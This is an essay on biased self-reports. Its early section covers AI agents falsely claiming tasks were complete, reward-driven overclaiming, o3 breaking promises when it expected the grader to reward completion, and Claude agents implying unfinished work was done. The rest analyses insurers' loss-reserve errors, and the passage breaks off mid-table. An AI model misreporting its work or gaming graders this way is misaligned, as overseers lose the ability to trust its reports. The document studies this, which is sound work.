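If the grader gives a detected false report the same 0 as an honest failure, then L is 0 and lying pays at any rate of checking below 100%. Checks that can fail make this worse. If half of the checks miss the falsehood, checking 20% of reports is only as good as checking 10% perfectly, and the penalty has to be 9. (Paying something for an honest admission of failure would lower the penalty needed, as a later section on reward schemes explains.)

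*EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on improving the environments in which agents train, describes a grader that gave a truthful report and a false one the same reward. The task was to deliver some audio clips by an authorized route and report accurately on the delivery. In two attempts, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The agent reported this truthfully in one attempt but claimed in the other that the delivery was complete. It later got permission and delivered the clips in both attempts. Both received full reward because the grader checked only the final state, so the reward didn't favor the false claim but didn't discourage it either.

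Yang and colleagues describe two cases in which training favored empty assurances. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy did not. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON began adding notes that its own answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers introduced a principle against judging its own performance. But in another test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

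### Evidence from frontier models

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, made false claims about its own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI attributed these claims to the model's training, in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful.

The closest thing to an experiment on w is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They studied versions of o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

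Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could not finish the task without breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

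The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the training run. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so by default it behaved much as if the grader rewarded completion.

A later model might just be better at absorbing documents and following whatever they say. Højmark and colleagues tested for this with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' behavior changed comparatively little during training. The shift toward the grader was weaker and less consistent on some of the coding tests, and the researchers don't know why.

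This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. But these were unreleased versions without safety training, and breaking a promise is different from inflating an estimate. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model planned to break its promise and wrote, "This is explicit deception". Training can produce false reports without any intent to deceive, but some models do reason their way to them.

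Pressure in the request can have a similar effect. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, an agent was told it would immediately lose points for honestly reporting that the code was unmodified. The agent understood the defect it was supposed to fix but overstated, based on limited tests, how much it had completed.

Evidence from everyday use is less controlled. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large and unusual tasks. The agents skipped the harder parts of a job and wrote reports that implied they had finished. They preferred to run narrow tests that were likely to pass rather than test the whole program. One agent told Greenblatt that the job was done after running a setup script that returned errors.

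Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames poor training incentives on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving out parts where a failure would show and for not mentioning the omission. Greenblatt doesn't think the agents were deliberately pursuing a goal of their own, and suspects a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning. This is one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and it can't show what happened in training, but it fits the prediction that bias is concentrated where checking is weakest.

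However, a false report may never have earned a reward. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. A model that learned to report completion would then have scored as well as one that learned to complete the work, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs. In that case, a higher L would have changed nothing, because there were no false reports to penalize, and the training would have needed harder tasks. The researchers did not test either explanation.

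*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a method for checking in advance whether training on a reward will lead a model to make claims it can't support. The experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school math, so it is unclear whether the method works for the agents discussed here.

### Do agents simply lose track?

A simpler explanation is that agents forget or misunderstand what they did. A long job can produce hundreds of tool results, and an agent that delegates may see only its helpers' summaries. Some of the cases described earlier seem to fit this explanation, such as the agent whose database routine discarded every command. Among the Claude models, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose when agents had to use helpers, as one would expect if the main agent didn't know what the helpers had read. Among the GPT models, that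 share was close to 100% with or without helpers, so their results don't add support for this explanation.

Poor memory doesn't explain the OverclaimBench results very well. The files fit in the context windows of the models tested. An agent that loses track should make its mistakes mostly when it has read nearly everything, since two unread files out of 240 are easier to overlook than 239. Yet agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it.

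Greenblatt found that agents, when asked directly, usually admitted at once that they had not followed the full instructions. This suggests the information was available to them when they wrote the report, but an agent may look back at its work for the first time only when asked, or may agree with whatever the user seems to suspect. Greenblatt concedes that for many of the examples it is unclear whether the agent lacked ability or was misaligned.

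The direction of the errors also counts against pure forgetfulness. An agent that forgets at random should sometimes fail to mention work it has done, or report failure after succeeding. The stronger agent that Kumar and colleagues tested erred only toward success. But an agent that had really lost track could still err this way if it had learned to end reports by saying that everything went well when it didn't know.

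The best way to separate the explanations is to change what an agent expects to gain without changing what it knows. Højmark and colleagues did this for promises, and the late version's behavior changed greatly. Guo and colleagues came close to doing it for reports when they stopped requiring an answer in a fixed format, and one model's rate of unreported failures fell by nearly half. The new wording made it easier for the agent to admit the failure, but could not have improved its memory of a broken tool.

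## How can bias be measured when the truth arrives years later?

Researchers can't experimentally change what an insurance company expects to gain from a report, as they can with an AI agent, so they study the revisions in Schedule P. Part 2 of the schedule has a row for each year in which losses occurred (the accident year) and a column for each year-end at which the insurer estimated them. Each row shows how the insurer's estimate for the same accidents and lawsuits changed over time.

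*In-House Provision of Corporate Services* (Weiss, Cheng and Lin, 2024) uses Nationwide Mutual's 2011 filing as an example. At the end of 2006, Nationwide estimated its losses for accident year 2006 at $7,073.9 million. By the end of 2011, it had lowered that estimate to $6,919.3 million. The first estimate was therefore $154.7 million, or 2.2%, too high.

As a formula,

reserve error = incurred losses as estimated in year t − the same losses as estimated in year t + n

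In the example, t is 2006 and n is 5. Incurred losses are what the insurer has already paid plus what it still expects to pay. Payments made by the end of year t are in both estimates and cancel out, so the difference is the error in the reserve. The error is positive if the insurer reserved too much.

Most studies divide the error by the insurer's total assets to compare large and small companies. Eastman notes that other ways of scaling generally give similar results. The UK insurers in *Leverage and Reinsurance Effects on Loss Reserves* (Veprauskaite and Adams, 2018) had an average surplus of about 30% of assets, so an error of 3% of assets would be about a tenth of their surplus.

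The reserve at the end of 2006 also covered older losses that Nationwide had not finished paying. The full error is the sum over all the rows, here in millions of dollars:

| Accident year | Estimate at end of 2006 | Estimate at end of 2011 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | 3,587.1 | 3,746.4 | −159.3 |
| 2002 | 5,956.8 | 5,933.3 | 23.5 |
| 2003 | 6,115.4 | 6,085.8 | 29.6 |
| 2004 | 6,339.4 | 6,263.2 | 76.2 |
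| 2005 | 6,791.5 | 6,745.7 | 45.8 |
| 2006 | 7,073.9 | 6,919.3 | 154.7 |
| Total | 35,864.1 | 35,693.6 | 170.5 |

Researchers call the total the calendar-year error and the figure for a single row an accident-year error. Nationwide reserved too much overall, but too little for its oldest losses. The calendar-year error is the better guide to whether management skewed the accounts, because reported surplus depends on the whole reserve. Barth and Eckles (2018) warn in *Anatomy of an Error* that a mistaken definition of reserve error has spread through journal articles, working papers and conference talks.

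Even correct definitions of the error can give very different figures. Veprauskaite and Adams count only the five most recent accident years, because older losses usually make up a small part of the reserve. Doing the same for Nationwide would leave out the first row of the table and nearly double the error, to $329.7 million.

### Estimates or payments

The formula above compares two estimates. Researchers call it the KFS error, after Kazenski, Feldhaus and Schneider. The main alternative, which Mary Weiss used in 1985, compares the first estimate with the money the insurer has actually paid:

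KFS error = incurred losses(t) − incurred losses(t + n)

Weiss error = incurred losses(t) − cumulative losses paid(t + n)

The difference between them is whatever the insurer still expects to pay on those losses in year t + n, so

Weiss error = KFS error + remaining reserve(t + n)

Suppose an insurer has paid 40 by the end of the first year and reserves another 50, which makes its incurred losses 90. Five years later it has paid 80 in total and expects to pay 15 more, so its new estimate is 95. The KFS error is 90 − 95 = −5, which means the insurer reserved too little, but the Weiss error is 90 − 80 = 10, which suggests it reserved too much.

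The Weiss error is based on past payments, which management cannot revise. But it counts unpaid claims as if they would cost nothing, so it makes insurers look more cautious than they are. The effect is largest for insurers whose claims take longest to pay, such as those that cover legal liability. The KFS error avoids this problem but relies on a second estimate from the same company. In Veprauskaite and Adams's sample of UK insurers from 1991 to 2005, over-reserving averaged 2% of assets on the Weiss measure and 1.4% on the KFS measure.

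Over-reserving found with the Weiss measure may reflect only slow payment. Grace and Leverty (2012), in *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, tested a range of incentives with two definitions of the error and found that many earlier conclusions depended on the definition. Weiss's own 2024 study with Cheng and Lin uses the KFS formula instead.

Discounting also complicates comparisons between countries. Veprauskaite and Adams note that US rules prohibited insurers from discounting their reserves, while UK rules allowed it to some degree. At 4% interest, 82 invested today will pay a claim of 100 in five years. An insurer that enters the discounted 82 has not underestimated the claim, but the formula gives an error of −18 unless the researcher adjusts for the discount.

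### How long to wait

A longer wait brings the later figure closer to the true cost, but it leaves fewer years to study. The latest annual statements are for 2025, so the most recent reserves that can be checked after five years are those from the end of 2020. With a ten-year wait, the most recent would be from 2015.

Nationwide's filing shows how much the horizon can matter. This is the calendar-year error in its 2006 reserve, measured after one to five years:

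| Years after 2006 | Error ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 |
| 2 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 87.1 |
| 4 | 137.5 |
| 5 | 170.5 |

After two years the reserve looked almost exactly right. After five the error was twelve times as large and still growing.

Most researchers use a five-year horizon. Schneider, Feldhaus and Kazenski (1992), in *Empirical Evidence for Alternative Loss Development Horizons*, traced this habit to a 1970 article by Forbes, who observed that insurers had settled 97% to 100% of claims after about four years. Forbes had looked only at injury claims against car drivers from 1944 to 1961. Liability insurance, which pays out slowly, has since become a larger part of the business. Weiss and colleagues still support their five-year horizon with a 1980 study's figure of 97% to 100% for car liability.

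Schneider and colleagues concluded that no single horizon suits every purpose. A short horizon seemed to be enough to detect that a group of insurers had misestimated their reserves, but an accurate figure for one insurer required a much longer one. This makes sense if late surprises are favorable for some insurers and unfavorable for others, and so partly cancel out across the group.

Barth, Eastman and Eckles (2019) revisited the question in *It's About Time* with far more data, which Conlin (2021), an actuary at the health insurer Aetna, describes as covering every licensed US property and casualty insurer over 20 years. They concluded that for most types of insurance, even ten years, the maximum Schedule P reports, may be too short to establish the final cost. Conlin says asbestos claims can take three to five decades. Most health claims are complete within 60 to 90 days.

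But Barth and colleagues also suggest that a fairly short horizon may be better for detecting deliberate manipulation. A court ruling eight years later can change what a claim costs, but it isn't evidence of what managers knew when they set the reserve. A researcher who waits for the final cost measures the error more accurately, but more of that error is due to luck.

### Why one error proves nothing

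Eastman calculates that another insurer, ACE American, had reserved about $1.3 billion too much at the end of 2006. Insurers in general reserved too much that year. In the sample that Weiss and colleagues studied, the average error for 2006 was +3.5% of assets. ACE American's error therefore doesn't by itself show that its managers were hiding profits from the tax authorities.

The average fell from −1.1% in 1999 to −3.5% in 2001, turned positive in 2004, peaked at +3.5% in 2007, and was still +2.9% in 2010. Weiss and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the industry over-reserved from 1993 to 1997 and under-reserved from 1998 to 2002.

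Much of this is outside any manager's control. If inflation rises unexpectedly or juries start to award more, all insurers face higher costs on claims they have already reserved for. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, found evidence that such shifts had produced large forecast errors across the industry.

Sensible estimation can make these shared errors larger. In *The impact of income smoothing on accounting aggregates* (2026), Cifci, Liu and colleagues compared US insurers' reserves with simple actuarial estimates. The reserves were closer to estimates that smooth results over time than to those that rely heavily on the latest claims. The reserves were accurate for each company's final losses, but their industry total was much less accurate than the total from estimates based heavily on the latest claims.

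Suppose that claims become 10% more expensive everywhere, and that each insurer's claims also vary by 20% from year to year through luck. An insurer that sees its costs rise can't tell whether the rise will last, so it may reasonably give the new figures a weight of only 30%. On average, insurers then raise their estimates by 3%, which leaves the industry's total about 7% too low. Averaging the raw figures from several hundred insurers would have shown the full 10%, because the luck cancels out. The industry therefore appears to understate its claims, even though each insurer made the best estimate it could from its own data.

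The earlier formula for a report, r = θ + b + e, therefore needs a correction. Random error averages out over many reports only if their errors are independent, but a thousand reserves from the same year may all be wrong for the same reason.

### Comparing insurers in the same year

Researchers deal with shared errors by splitting the reserve error into three parts:

reserve error = effect of the year + insurer's bias + insurer's own luck

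Subtracting the average for the year removes the first part. An insurer with an error of −5% of assets in 2001 was 1.5 percentage points below its peers' average. The same error in 2007 would have put it 8.5 points below.

The peers also need to sell similar insurance. Walling and Brandt (2013), in *Effects of Loss Reserve Margins on Calendar Year Results*, found that unexpected reserve revisions in commercial insurance follow cycles. In a bad year for commercial claims, an insurer that mostly covers businesses will seem to have under-reserved compared with one that mostly covers homes, even if the two were equally honest.

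Weiss and colleagues handle both problems with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how the error varies with one characteristic when the others are held equal. Their regression adjusts separately for each year and accounts for an insurer's size, growth, ownership, use of reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), and how much of its business is personal insurance or slow-paying commercial insurance. But if insurers that bias their reserves also tend to grow quickly, for example, holding growth equal hides part of the bias.

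After these adjustments, any one company's errors are still mostly noise. Errors in the sample had a standard deviation of 7.7% of assets. Suppose an insurer's errors vary that much through luck, and it also sets its reserve too low by 2% of assets every year. After 20 years, its average error would have a standard error of 7.7/√20 = 1.7 percentage points, so the bias would be hard to distinguish from luck. In a group of 400 insurers with the same bias, the standard error for a single year would be 0.4 points after removing the effect of the year, and the bias would be easy to detect. Researchers can therefore show that an incentive affects a group of insurers without being able to identify which ones responded to it.

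Even 1.7 points is too optimistic, because a company's errors in successive years are not independent. Nationwide's reserves at the end of 2006 and 2007 covered many of the same claims, so a mistake about those claims counts in both years. Weiss and colleagues use a method that allows for this dependence.

Groups defined by financial health need particular care because a bad year changes who belongs to them. Weak insurers account for about 37% of the sample's observations from 1999 to 2002 and 14% of those from 2003 to 2010. If a researcher pooled the years without adjusting for year, the weak insurers' errors would partly reflect the effects of bad years, when more insurers were weak.

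### Bias that the comparison can miss

Subtracting the year's average also removes any bias that all insurers share. If every insurer set its reserve too low by 3% of assets in the same year, the method would not detect it. It can only detect differences in bias between insurers, so it works best for incentives that some insurers have and others lack.

Comparing first and later estimates also can't separate judgment from luck. Eastman describes the comparison as a direct measure of managerial bias, and Weiss and colleagues use similar words in their main text. But they concede in a footnote that the error also includes honest mistakes, and that they would ideally study only the deliberate part, which is not straightforward to isolate. Luck that is unrelated to the incentive only makes the results less precise. If bad luck also creates the incentive, as it can for insurers in financial trouble,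 even a large sample won't separate luck from judgment.

Management can shade the later estimate too. Suppose a set of claims will cost 100 and the insurer first estimates 90. Five years later it has paid 80 and should expect to pay another 20, but it records only 12. Its new estimate is 92, so the KFS error is −2 instead of the true −10. An insurer that shades both estimates in the same direction will look more accurate than it is. If it shaded the first estimate down but now prefers a high reserve, the first estimate will look worse than it was. Management has less room to shade the estimate as the insurer pays the claims. That is a reason to wait longer, but a longer wait also lets more luck affect the measured error.

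Weiss and colleagues kept 7,455 of their 16,877 yearly observations. They dropped cases in which the first and later estimates differed by more than 50%, which removes some misprints and freak events but perhaps also some of the most biased reserves. They also left out insurers that did more than a quarter of their business in certain fields, including workers' compensation, so their results may not apply to those fields.

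An insurer that fails within five years may leave no later estimate to compare with the first. Under-reserving is a common reason for failure. Weiss and colleagues cite a study by the rating agency A.M. Best that attributed 42% of US property and casualty insolvencies to inadequate prices or reserves. Veprauskaite and Adams attribute the 2001 collapses of Independent Insurance in the UK and HIH in Australia to under-reserving.

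Leaving out a few failed insurers can change an average considerably. Suppose that 95 of 100 insurers survive with an average error of +1.5% of assets, while the other five fail with errors of −30%. The survivors appear to have over-reserved, but the average for all 100 is about zero. Studies that can only measure survivors are therefore likely to underestimate how often insurers, especially those in the worst financial condition, set their reserves too low.

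## Do insurers in financial trouble understate what they owe?

On average, insurers in financial trouble understate what they owe by a large amount. Researchers disagree about why. Managers may choose a low reserve to hide the trouble, or they may have set the reserve too low by honest mistake and caused the trouble that way.

Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, found that managers of financially weak insurers set lower reserves for unpaid claims than other managers did, after allowing for outside economic influences. Managers whose companies were "close" to attracting regulators' attention set them lower still. Petroni had reasoned that a healthy insurer gains little by understating its unpaid claims, while one close to trouble can gain time, so the temptation to understate should grow as an insurer's true position gets worse.

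In data that Weiss and colleagues collected for 1999 to 2010, weak insurers understated their reserves by an average of 7.3% of assets (1,546 yearly observations), while healthy insurers overstated theirs by an average of 3.7% (5,909). If a weak insurer reports a surplus of 15% of its assets, a 7.3% understatement means that almost half of that surplus doesn't exist.

Weak insurers had a lower average than healthy ones in each of the 12 years, by 9.4 to 12.1 percentage points, so the mix of good and bad years doesn't explain this difference. Even in 2007, when insurers in general had reserved too much, weak insurers' reserves were too low by 5.6% of assets.

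However, these averages don't adjust for other differences between the two groups. Weak insurers' premiums grew by an average of 16.7% a year, compared with 5.6% for healthy insurers. A fast-growing insurer has little experience with many of its customers' claims, so it may misjudge them without meaning to mislead. Weiss and colleagues also found that the two groups' reserves responded so differently to other influences that a single regression could not describe both.

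### Staying below four unusual ratios

US regulators look more closely at an insurer when four or more of its IRIS ratios, which screen for problems with leverage, profitability, liquidity and reserves, fall outside the usual range. A manager who expects four ratios to fall outside it therefore has a reason to bring one back in. Eastman notes that understating reserves improves eight of the 12 ratios, worsens one and leaves the rest unchanged.

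Suppose an insurer has assets of 200, liabilities of 170 and premiums of 95. Its surplus is 30, so its ratio of premiums to surplus is 3.2, above the usual range, which ends at 3. If management lowers the reserve by 4, or 2% of assets, the surplus rises to 34 and the ratio falls to 2.8. The same change raises the year's profit, which helps with other ratios.

In *Do insurers manipulate loss reserves to mask solvency problems?* (2004), Gaver and Paterson examined insurers that would have had four or more unusual ratios if they had not adjusted their loss reserves. Almost two-thirds of them reported fewer than four. Gaver and Paterson concluded that insurers had managed their reserves to stay under that limit of four, and that this can delay a needed intervention, sometimes for a long time.

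Researchers estimate how many unusual ratios an insurer would have had by removing the reserve error that later revisions revealed. This treats every error as if management could have avoided it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 honest insurers, 100 report four or more unusual ratios. Claims then turn out differently than expected. After the accounts are corrected, 90 of the other 900 insurers have four or more, and 50 of the original 100 have fewer. A researcher would count 140 insurers that should have reported four or more and find that 90 of them (64%) had reported fewer, although none had manipulated its accounts.

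The numbers in this example are invented, and luck may affect real insurers less. But the example shows that a figure of two-thirds can't prove manipulation by itself. Better evidence would be a pattern that luck is unlikely to produce, such as a sudden change in reserve errors at a threshold.

### Small profits

Zero profit is a threshold of this kind, since a small loss looks much worse to most readers than a small profit. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2003), in *Management of the loss reserve accrual and the distribution of earnings*, found that insurers with small profits had understated their reserves relative to insurers with small losses. Luck should affect both groups about equally, because their results are otherwise nearly the same. The obvious explanation is that some insurers facing a small loss lowered their reserves enough to avoid reporting it.

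Beaver and colleagues found this pattern among both healthy and distressed insurers. It appeared in publicly traded companies and in mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, but not in privately held companies. One possible reason is that privately held companies have a few owners who know the business well and don't need to rely on its reported profit.

Reserves also varied with profits among insurers that were far from breaking even. Insurers with small profits had used their reserves most to raise reported income, while those with the highest profits had used them most to lower it. Chance alone would produce the opposite pattern among the most profitable insurers. An insurer that accidentally sets its reserve too low reports too much profit, so this group should include many that had under-reserved.

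Comparing insurers by reported profit has a weakness, however. Zhang (2014), in *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Investment Income of Property/Casualty Insurance Companies*, illustrates it with an insurer that aims to report $100 million every year:

| Profit with an accurate reserve ($ million) | Reserve error ($ million) | Reported profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | 100 |
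| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 115 | +15 | 100 |

The insurer adjusts its reserve in two of the three years but reports the same profit in all three. A researcher who sorts the years by reported profit would put them in one group, where the errors partly cancel out. Zhang concludes that the method can detect manipulation around zero and at the extremes but may miss it in between.

### Ratings below target

Insurers also care about their financial strength ratings, in which the agency A.M. Best grades their ability to pay claims. An insurer with a low rating can lose customers, especially businesses, many of which refuse to buy insurance from a company rated below A−. A rating higher than necessary does little harm.

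Eastman tested whether insurers' reserves reflect this difference, using 18,680 yearly observations of 1,909 US insurers from 1992 to 2008. Because insurers rarely announce what rating they want, Eastman used a statistical model to estimate each one's target as the most likely rating for a company of its size, profitability, growth and type of business.

Insurers rated below their target tended to under-reserve, and more so the further below it they were. Eastman found no sign that insurers rated above their target adjusted their reserves in either direction. The regression controlled for other influences, including each insurer's estimated risk of insolvency. A simple table of average errors by actual and target rating, without those controls, shows no strong trend.

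Cause and effect could also run the other way. An insurer that under-reserves looks stronger in its accounts, so the model predicts a higher rating. But A.M. Best makes its own estimate of an insurer's reserves, and if it notices the shortfall, it may give a lower rating than the model predicts. The under-reserving would then have caused the insurer to fall below its "target".

Eastman's other tests partly answer this. The result also held for insurers that mainly cover businesses when Eastman set their target at A−, and understating reserves can't raise a fixed target. But A.M. Best may have rated some of these insurers below A− because it doubted their reserves.

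### Are they hiding from regulators?

Grace and Leverty found strong evidence that weak insurers under-reserve more than others, but they doubt that these insurers do it to avoid regulators. According to Zhang, whose dissertation Leverty supervised, Grace and Leverty repeated Gaver and Paterson's analysis and got a consistent result, but didn't think it revealed the motive.

They argue that an insurer that lowers its reserve for any reason will usually report fewer unusual ratios, because under-reserving improves eight of the 12. Its managers may have wanted to keep profits steady from year to year or to reassure customers, without thinking about the regulator.

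Grace and Leverty therefore measured weakness by an insurer's estimated probability of failure instead of its number of unusual ratios. The more likely an insurer was to fail, the more it under-reserved. General weakness thus explains some of the under-reserving that might otherwise be attributed to the regulator's limit.

The two explanations make different predictions. If insurers are trying to stay below four unusual ratios, those that can only just manage it should under-reserve the most. An insurer that would have nine unusual ratios can't believably adjust its estimates enough to get below four, so it has no reason to try. If insurers want to look sound to everyone, they should under-reserve more as failure becomes more likely. Petroni's finding about insurers close to regulatory attention fits the first prediction, and Grace and Leverty's finding about the probability of failure fits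 the second.

It is hard to tell these apart with the available data because the two measures of weakness overlap. Eastman, who used a measure similar to Grace and Leverty's, predicted insolvency from the IRIS ratios. An insurer with many unusual ratios will therefore usually also have a high estimated probability of failure, and a regression can't easily separate their effects. Grace and Leverty's results are a good reason to doubt the regulatory motive, but they don't rule it out.

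The small-profit result is also less certain than it appears. Grace and Leverty found no evidence that insurers manage reserves to avoid reporting a loss. According to Eastman, they attribute this to having adjusted for a wider range of incentives than Beaver and colleagues did. But Zhang notes that in an earlier paper, from 2010, Grace and Leverty found more under-reserving among insurers with small profits than among those with losses. The result seems to depend on what else the researcher adjusts for.

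### When the low reserve comes first

All these studies treat financial weakness as a possible cause of low reserves, but low reserves can also weaken an insurer, even an honest one.

Suppose an insurer sells policies for 100 and expects claims of 80, but the true cost will be 95. Because it uses the same estimate to set its prices and its reserves, both are too low. The low prices attract customers, so it grows. After a few years, higher claims than expected use up its surplus, and regulators classify it as weak. Its actuaries have noticed the higher costs by then, but they cautiously give the new evidence half the weight and assume claims of 87.5 on the next policies. The weak insurer is therefore still under-reserved, although nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

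The IRIS ratios strengthen this connection because three of the 12 directly measure problems with reserves. Two measure how much the insurer has revised its estimates, over the past year and over the past two years, and the third measures how far its current reserve appears to fall short. An insurer that recently discovered a shortfall is therefore more likely to count as weak. Its current reserve is also more likely to be too low again, because it covers many of the same claims as last year's.

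Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring weakness differently. Eastman notes that Petroni still found under-reserving among weak insurers when the measure of weakness did not depend on the number of unusual ratios, so the design of the ratios can't be the whole explanation. But an insurer that has underestimated its claims will eventually look weak on almost any financial measure.

The results also depend on whether researchers use the accounts as the insurer reported them or correct them with hindsight. An insurer that reserves too little looks healthier in its reported accounts than it is. Some of the worst under-reservers may therefore be classed as healthy, which makes the gap in under-reserving between weak and healthy insurers look too small. Correcting the accounts moves these insurers to the weak group, but it also moves honest insurers whose claims happened to cost more than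 expected, which makes the gap look too large.

### Evidence from the UK and Korea

Studies from other countries measure financial weakness differently, so their results depend less on the peculiarities of the IRIS ratios. Veprauskaite and Adams used leverage, an insurer's claims liabilities as a share of its assets. They found that financially weak UK insurers reserved too little, as in the United States, but that insurers whose claims liabilities reached about 90% of assets reserved too much.

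Veprauskaite and Adams attribute the reversal to the powers of the UK regulator, which can make an insurer in serious difficulty raise more capital or increase its reserves. If they are right, a troubled insurer can understate its claims only until the regulator steps in.

The reversal may also be partly an effect of how leverage is measured. Reserves are a large part of claims liabilities, so reserving too much raises an insurer's reported leverage, and the most leveraged group will contain a disproportionate share of insurers that did so. Some highly leveraged insurers that reserved too little may also have failed before anyone could measure their errors. Below the most leveraged group, the main result is more convincing because under-reserving lowers reported leverage. A finding that more leveraged insurers under-reserve is therefore less likely to result from the measure itself.

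In Korea, Kim and Lee (2003), in *Discretionary Accounting for Loss Reserves in the Korean Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, measured weakness by the grades that the insurance supervisor gave to each company. Insurers with one of the two lower grades had set their reserves 10.4% too low on average, and those with one of the two higher grades had set them 6.9% too high. (These are percentages of the later estimate of the claims rather than of the insurer's assets, so they aren't comparable with the US figures.)

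Korean insurers had a particular reason to understate their claims. The rules limited the premiums an insurer could write in a year to five times its solvency margin, a regulatory measure of its capital. A lower reserve for claims raised that margin and let the insurer sell more policies.

The Korean study is small, with 33 observations from 11 insurers over three years. Individual reserves ranged from about 30% too high to about 66% too low. Kim and Lee measured the errors after only two years, when insurers had settled about 70% of claims. The supervisor also based its grades partly on the insurers' own accounts. The study provides some evidence for the general pattern but little about its size.

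### Motive or misjudgment?

The clearest evidence of motive would come from a change in what insurers gain by under-reserving while claims stayed equally hard to predict. Changes in regulation sometimes come close to this. In 1994, US regulators introduced capital requirements based on each insurer's risks. Eastman describes a 1999 study in which the same two researchers who examined the four-ratio limit argued that the new rules had changed insurers' incentives to keep their IRIS ratios within the usual range. They found evidence that reserves had changed accordingly. Honest mistakes about future claims shouldn't depend on which test the regulator uses. But other things may have changed in the same years, so a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

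Another approach uses a source of financial pressure unrelated to claims. Zhang used investment income, which depends mostly on interest rates and financial markets and which an insurer can't change by altering its reserve. In 11,210 yearly observations of US insurers from 1996 to 2007, insurers set aside less for claims when their investment income was lower, either over-reserving less or under-reserving more.

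Honest mistakes don't easily explain this. Unexpected inflation could link investments to claims, but it would tend to raise interest rates and the cost of claims together. Insurers would then under-reserve when their investment income was high, which is the opposite of what Zhang found. Managers who want steadier profits, or who want to postpone tax in a good year, would behave in the way Zhang observed. Either way, the reserve seems to depend partly on what management wants to report.

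However, Zhang's result concerns insurers in general. It shows that managers use their discretion over reserves, which makes it more plausible that managers of troubled insurers do so too, but it doesn't establish how much of the 7.3% shortfall is deliberate. Measuring that would require knowing what management believed when it set the reserve. The estimate recommended by the insurer's own actuaries would be a good substitute, but Schedule P contains only the figure management chose.

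On present evidence, under-reserving by weak insurers is probably only partly deliberate, and nobody has found a reliable way to separate the deliberate part from the rest. This matters for choosing a remedy, because heavier penalties would discourage managers from deliberately understating what they owe, but an insurer that has misread its own claims needs better data or a second opinion.

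## Do taxes, price regulation and pay also move the reserve?

Taxes, price regulation and executive pay all appear to influence reserves, in different directions. This helps to separate motive from misjudgment. An insurer in financial trouble may have misread its claims, but a new tax rate doesn't change how many car accidents customers have, so a reserve that moves with the tax rate suggests a motive.

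### What a postponed dollar of tax is worth

US insurers deduct additions to their loss reserves from taxable income. An insurer that reserves a dollar too much this year and corrects the error next year therefore pays less tax now and more later. Its gain is

t(this year) − t(next year) / (1 + i)

where t is the tax rate and i is the interest rate after tax. If the tax rate stays the same, the insurer gains only a year's interest on the postponed tax, which in 1985 came to about two cents per dollar.

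The Tax Reform Act of 1986 temporarily made postponing income much more valuable. It cut the corporate tax rate from 46% in 1986 to 40% in 1987 and 34% in 1988. An insurer that moved a dollar of income from 1986 to 1987 paid 40 cents of tax instead of 46, saving six cents even without interest. Moving a dollar from 1987 to 1988 also saved six cents at the full rates.

The law also required insurers to discount their reserves for tax purposes from 1987, which means that they could deduct only the present value of what they expected to pay. Bradford and Logue assumed an average deduction of 80 cents for each dollar of reserve and calculated the gain for each year, including interest:

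| Year of the extra dollar | Tax rate that year | Tax rate next year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 46% | 46% | 2 cents |
| 1986 | 46% | 40% | 7 cents |
| 1987 | 40% | 34% | 6 cents |
| 1988 | 34% | 34% | 1 cent |

A transitional "fresh start" rule increased the gain further for new claims. Suppose an insurer added an unnecessary dollar to its reserve for malpractice claims from 1986. It deducted the whole dollar that year and saved 46 cents in tax. At the start of 1987, the new law revalued that dollar at its discounted value, about 69 cents. When the insurer removed it from the reserve that year, only the 69 cents counted as income, and the insurer paid 40% tax on it, about 28 cents. With interest, the insurer gained 19 cents. For car liability, where insurers pay claims sooner and discounting matters less, the gain was 12 cents.

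Congress anticipated this and excluded additions that insurers made in 1986 to their reserves for older claims, but it left the incentive in place for 1986 claims. Bradford and Logue's figures imply that overstating the reserves for those claims by 10% would have been worth about $1.1 billion to the industry.

### What insurers did in 1986

Bradford and Logue compared the industry's first estimate of each year's losses with its estimate five years later. A rise means that insurers had first reserved too little, and a fall that they had reserved too much. ("Other liability" covers claims such as those for injuries on business premises.)

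| Year of the losses | Car liability | Other liability | Medical malpractice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | +7% | +38% | +27% |
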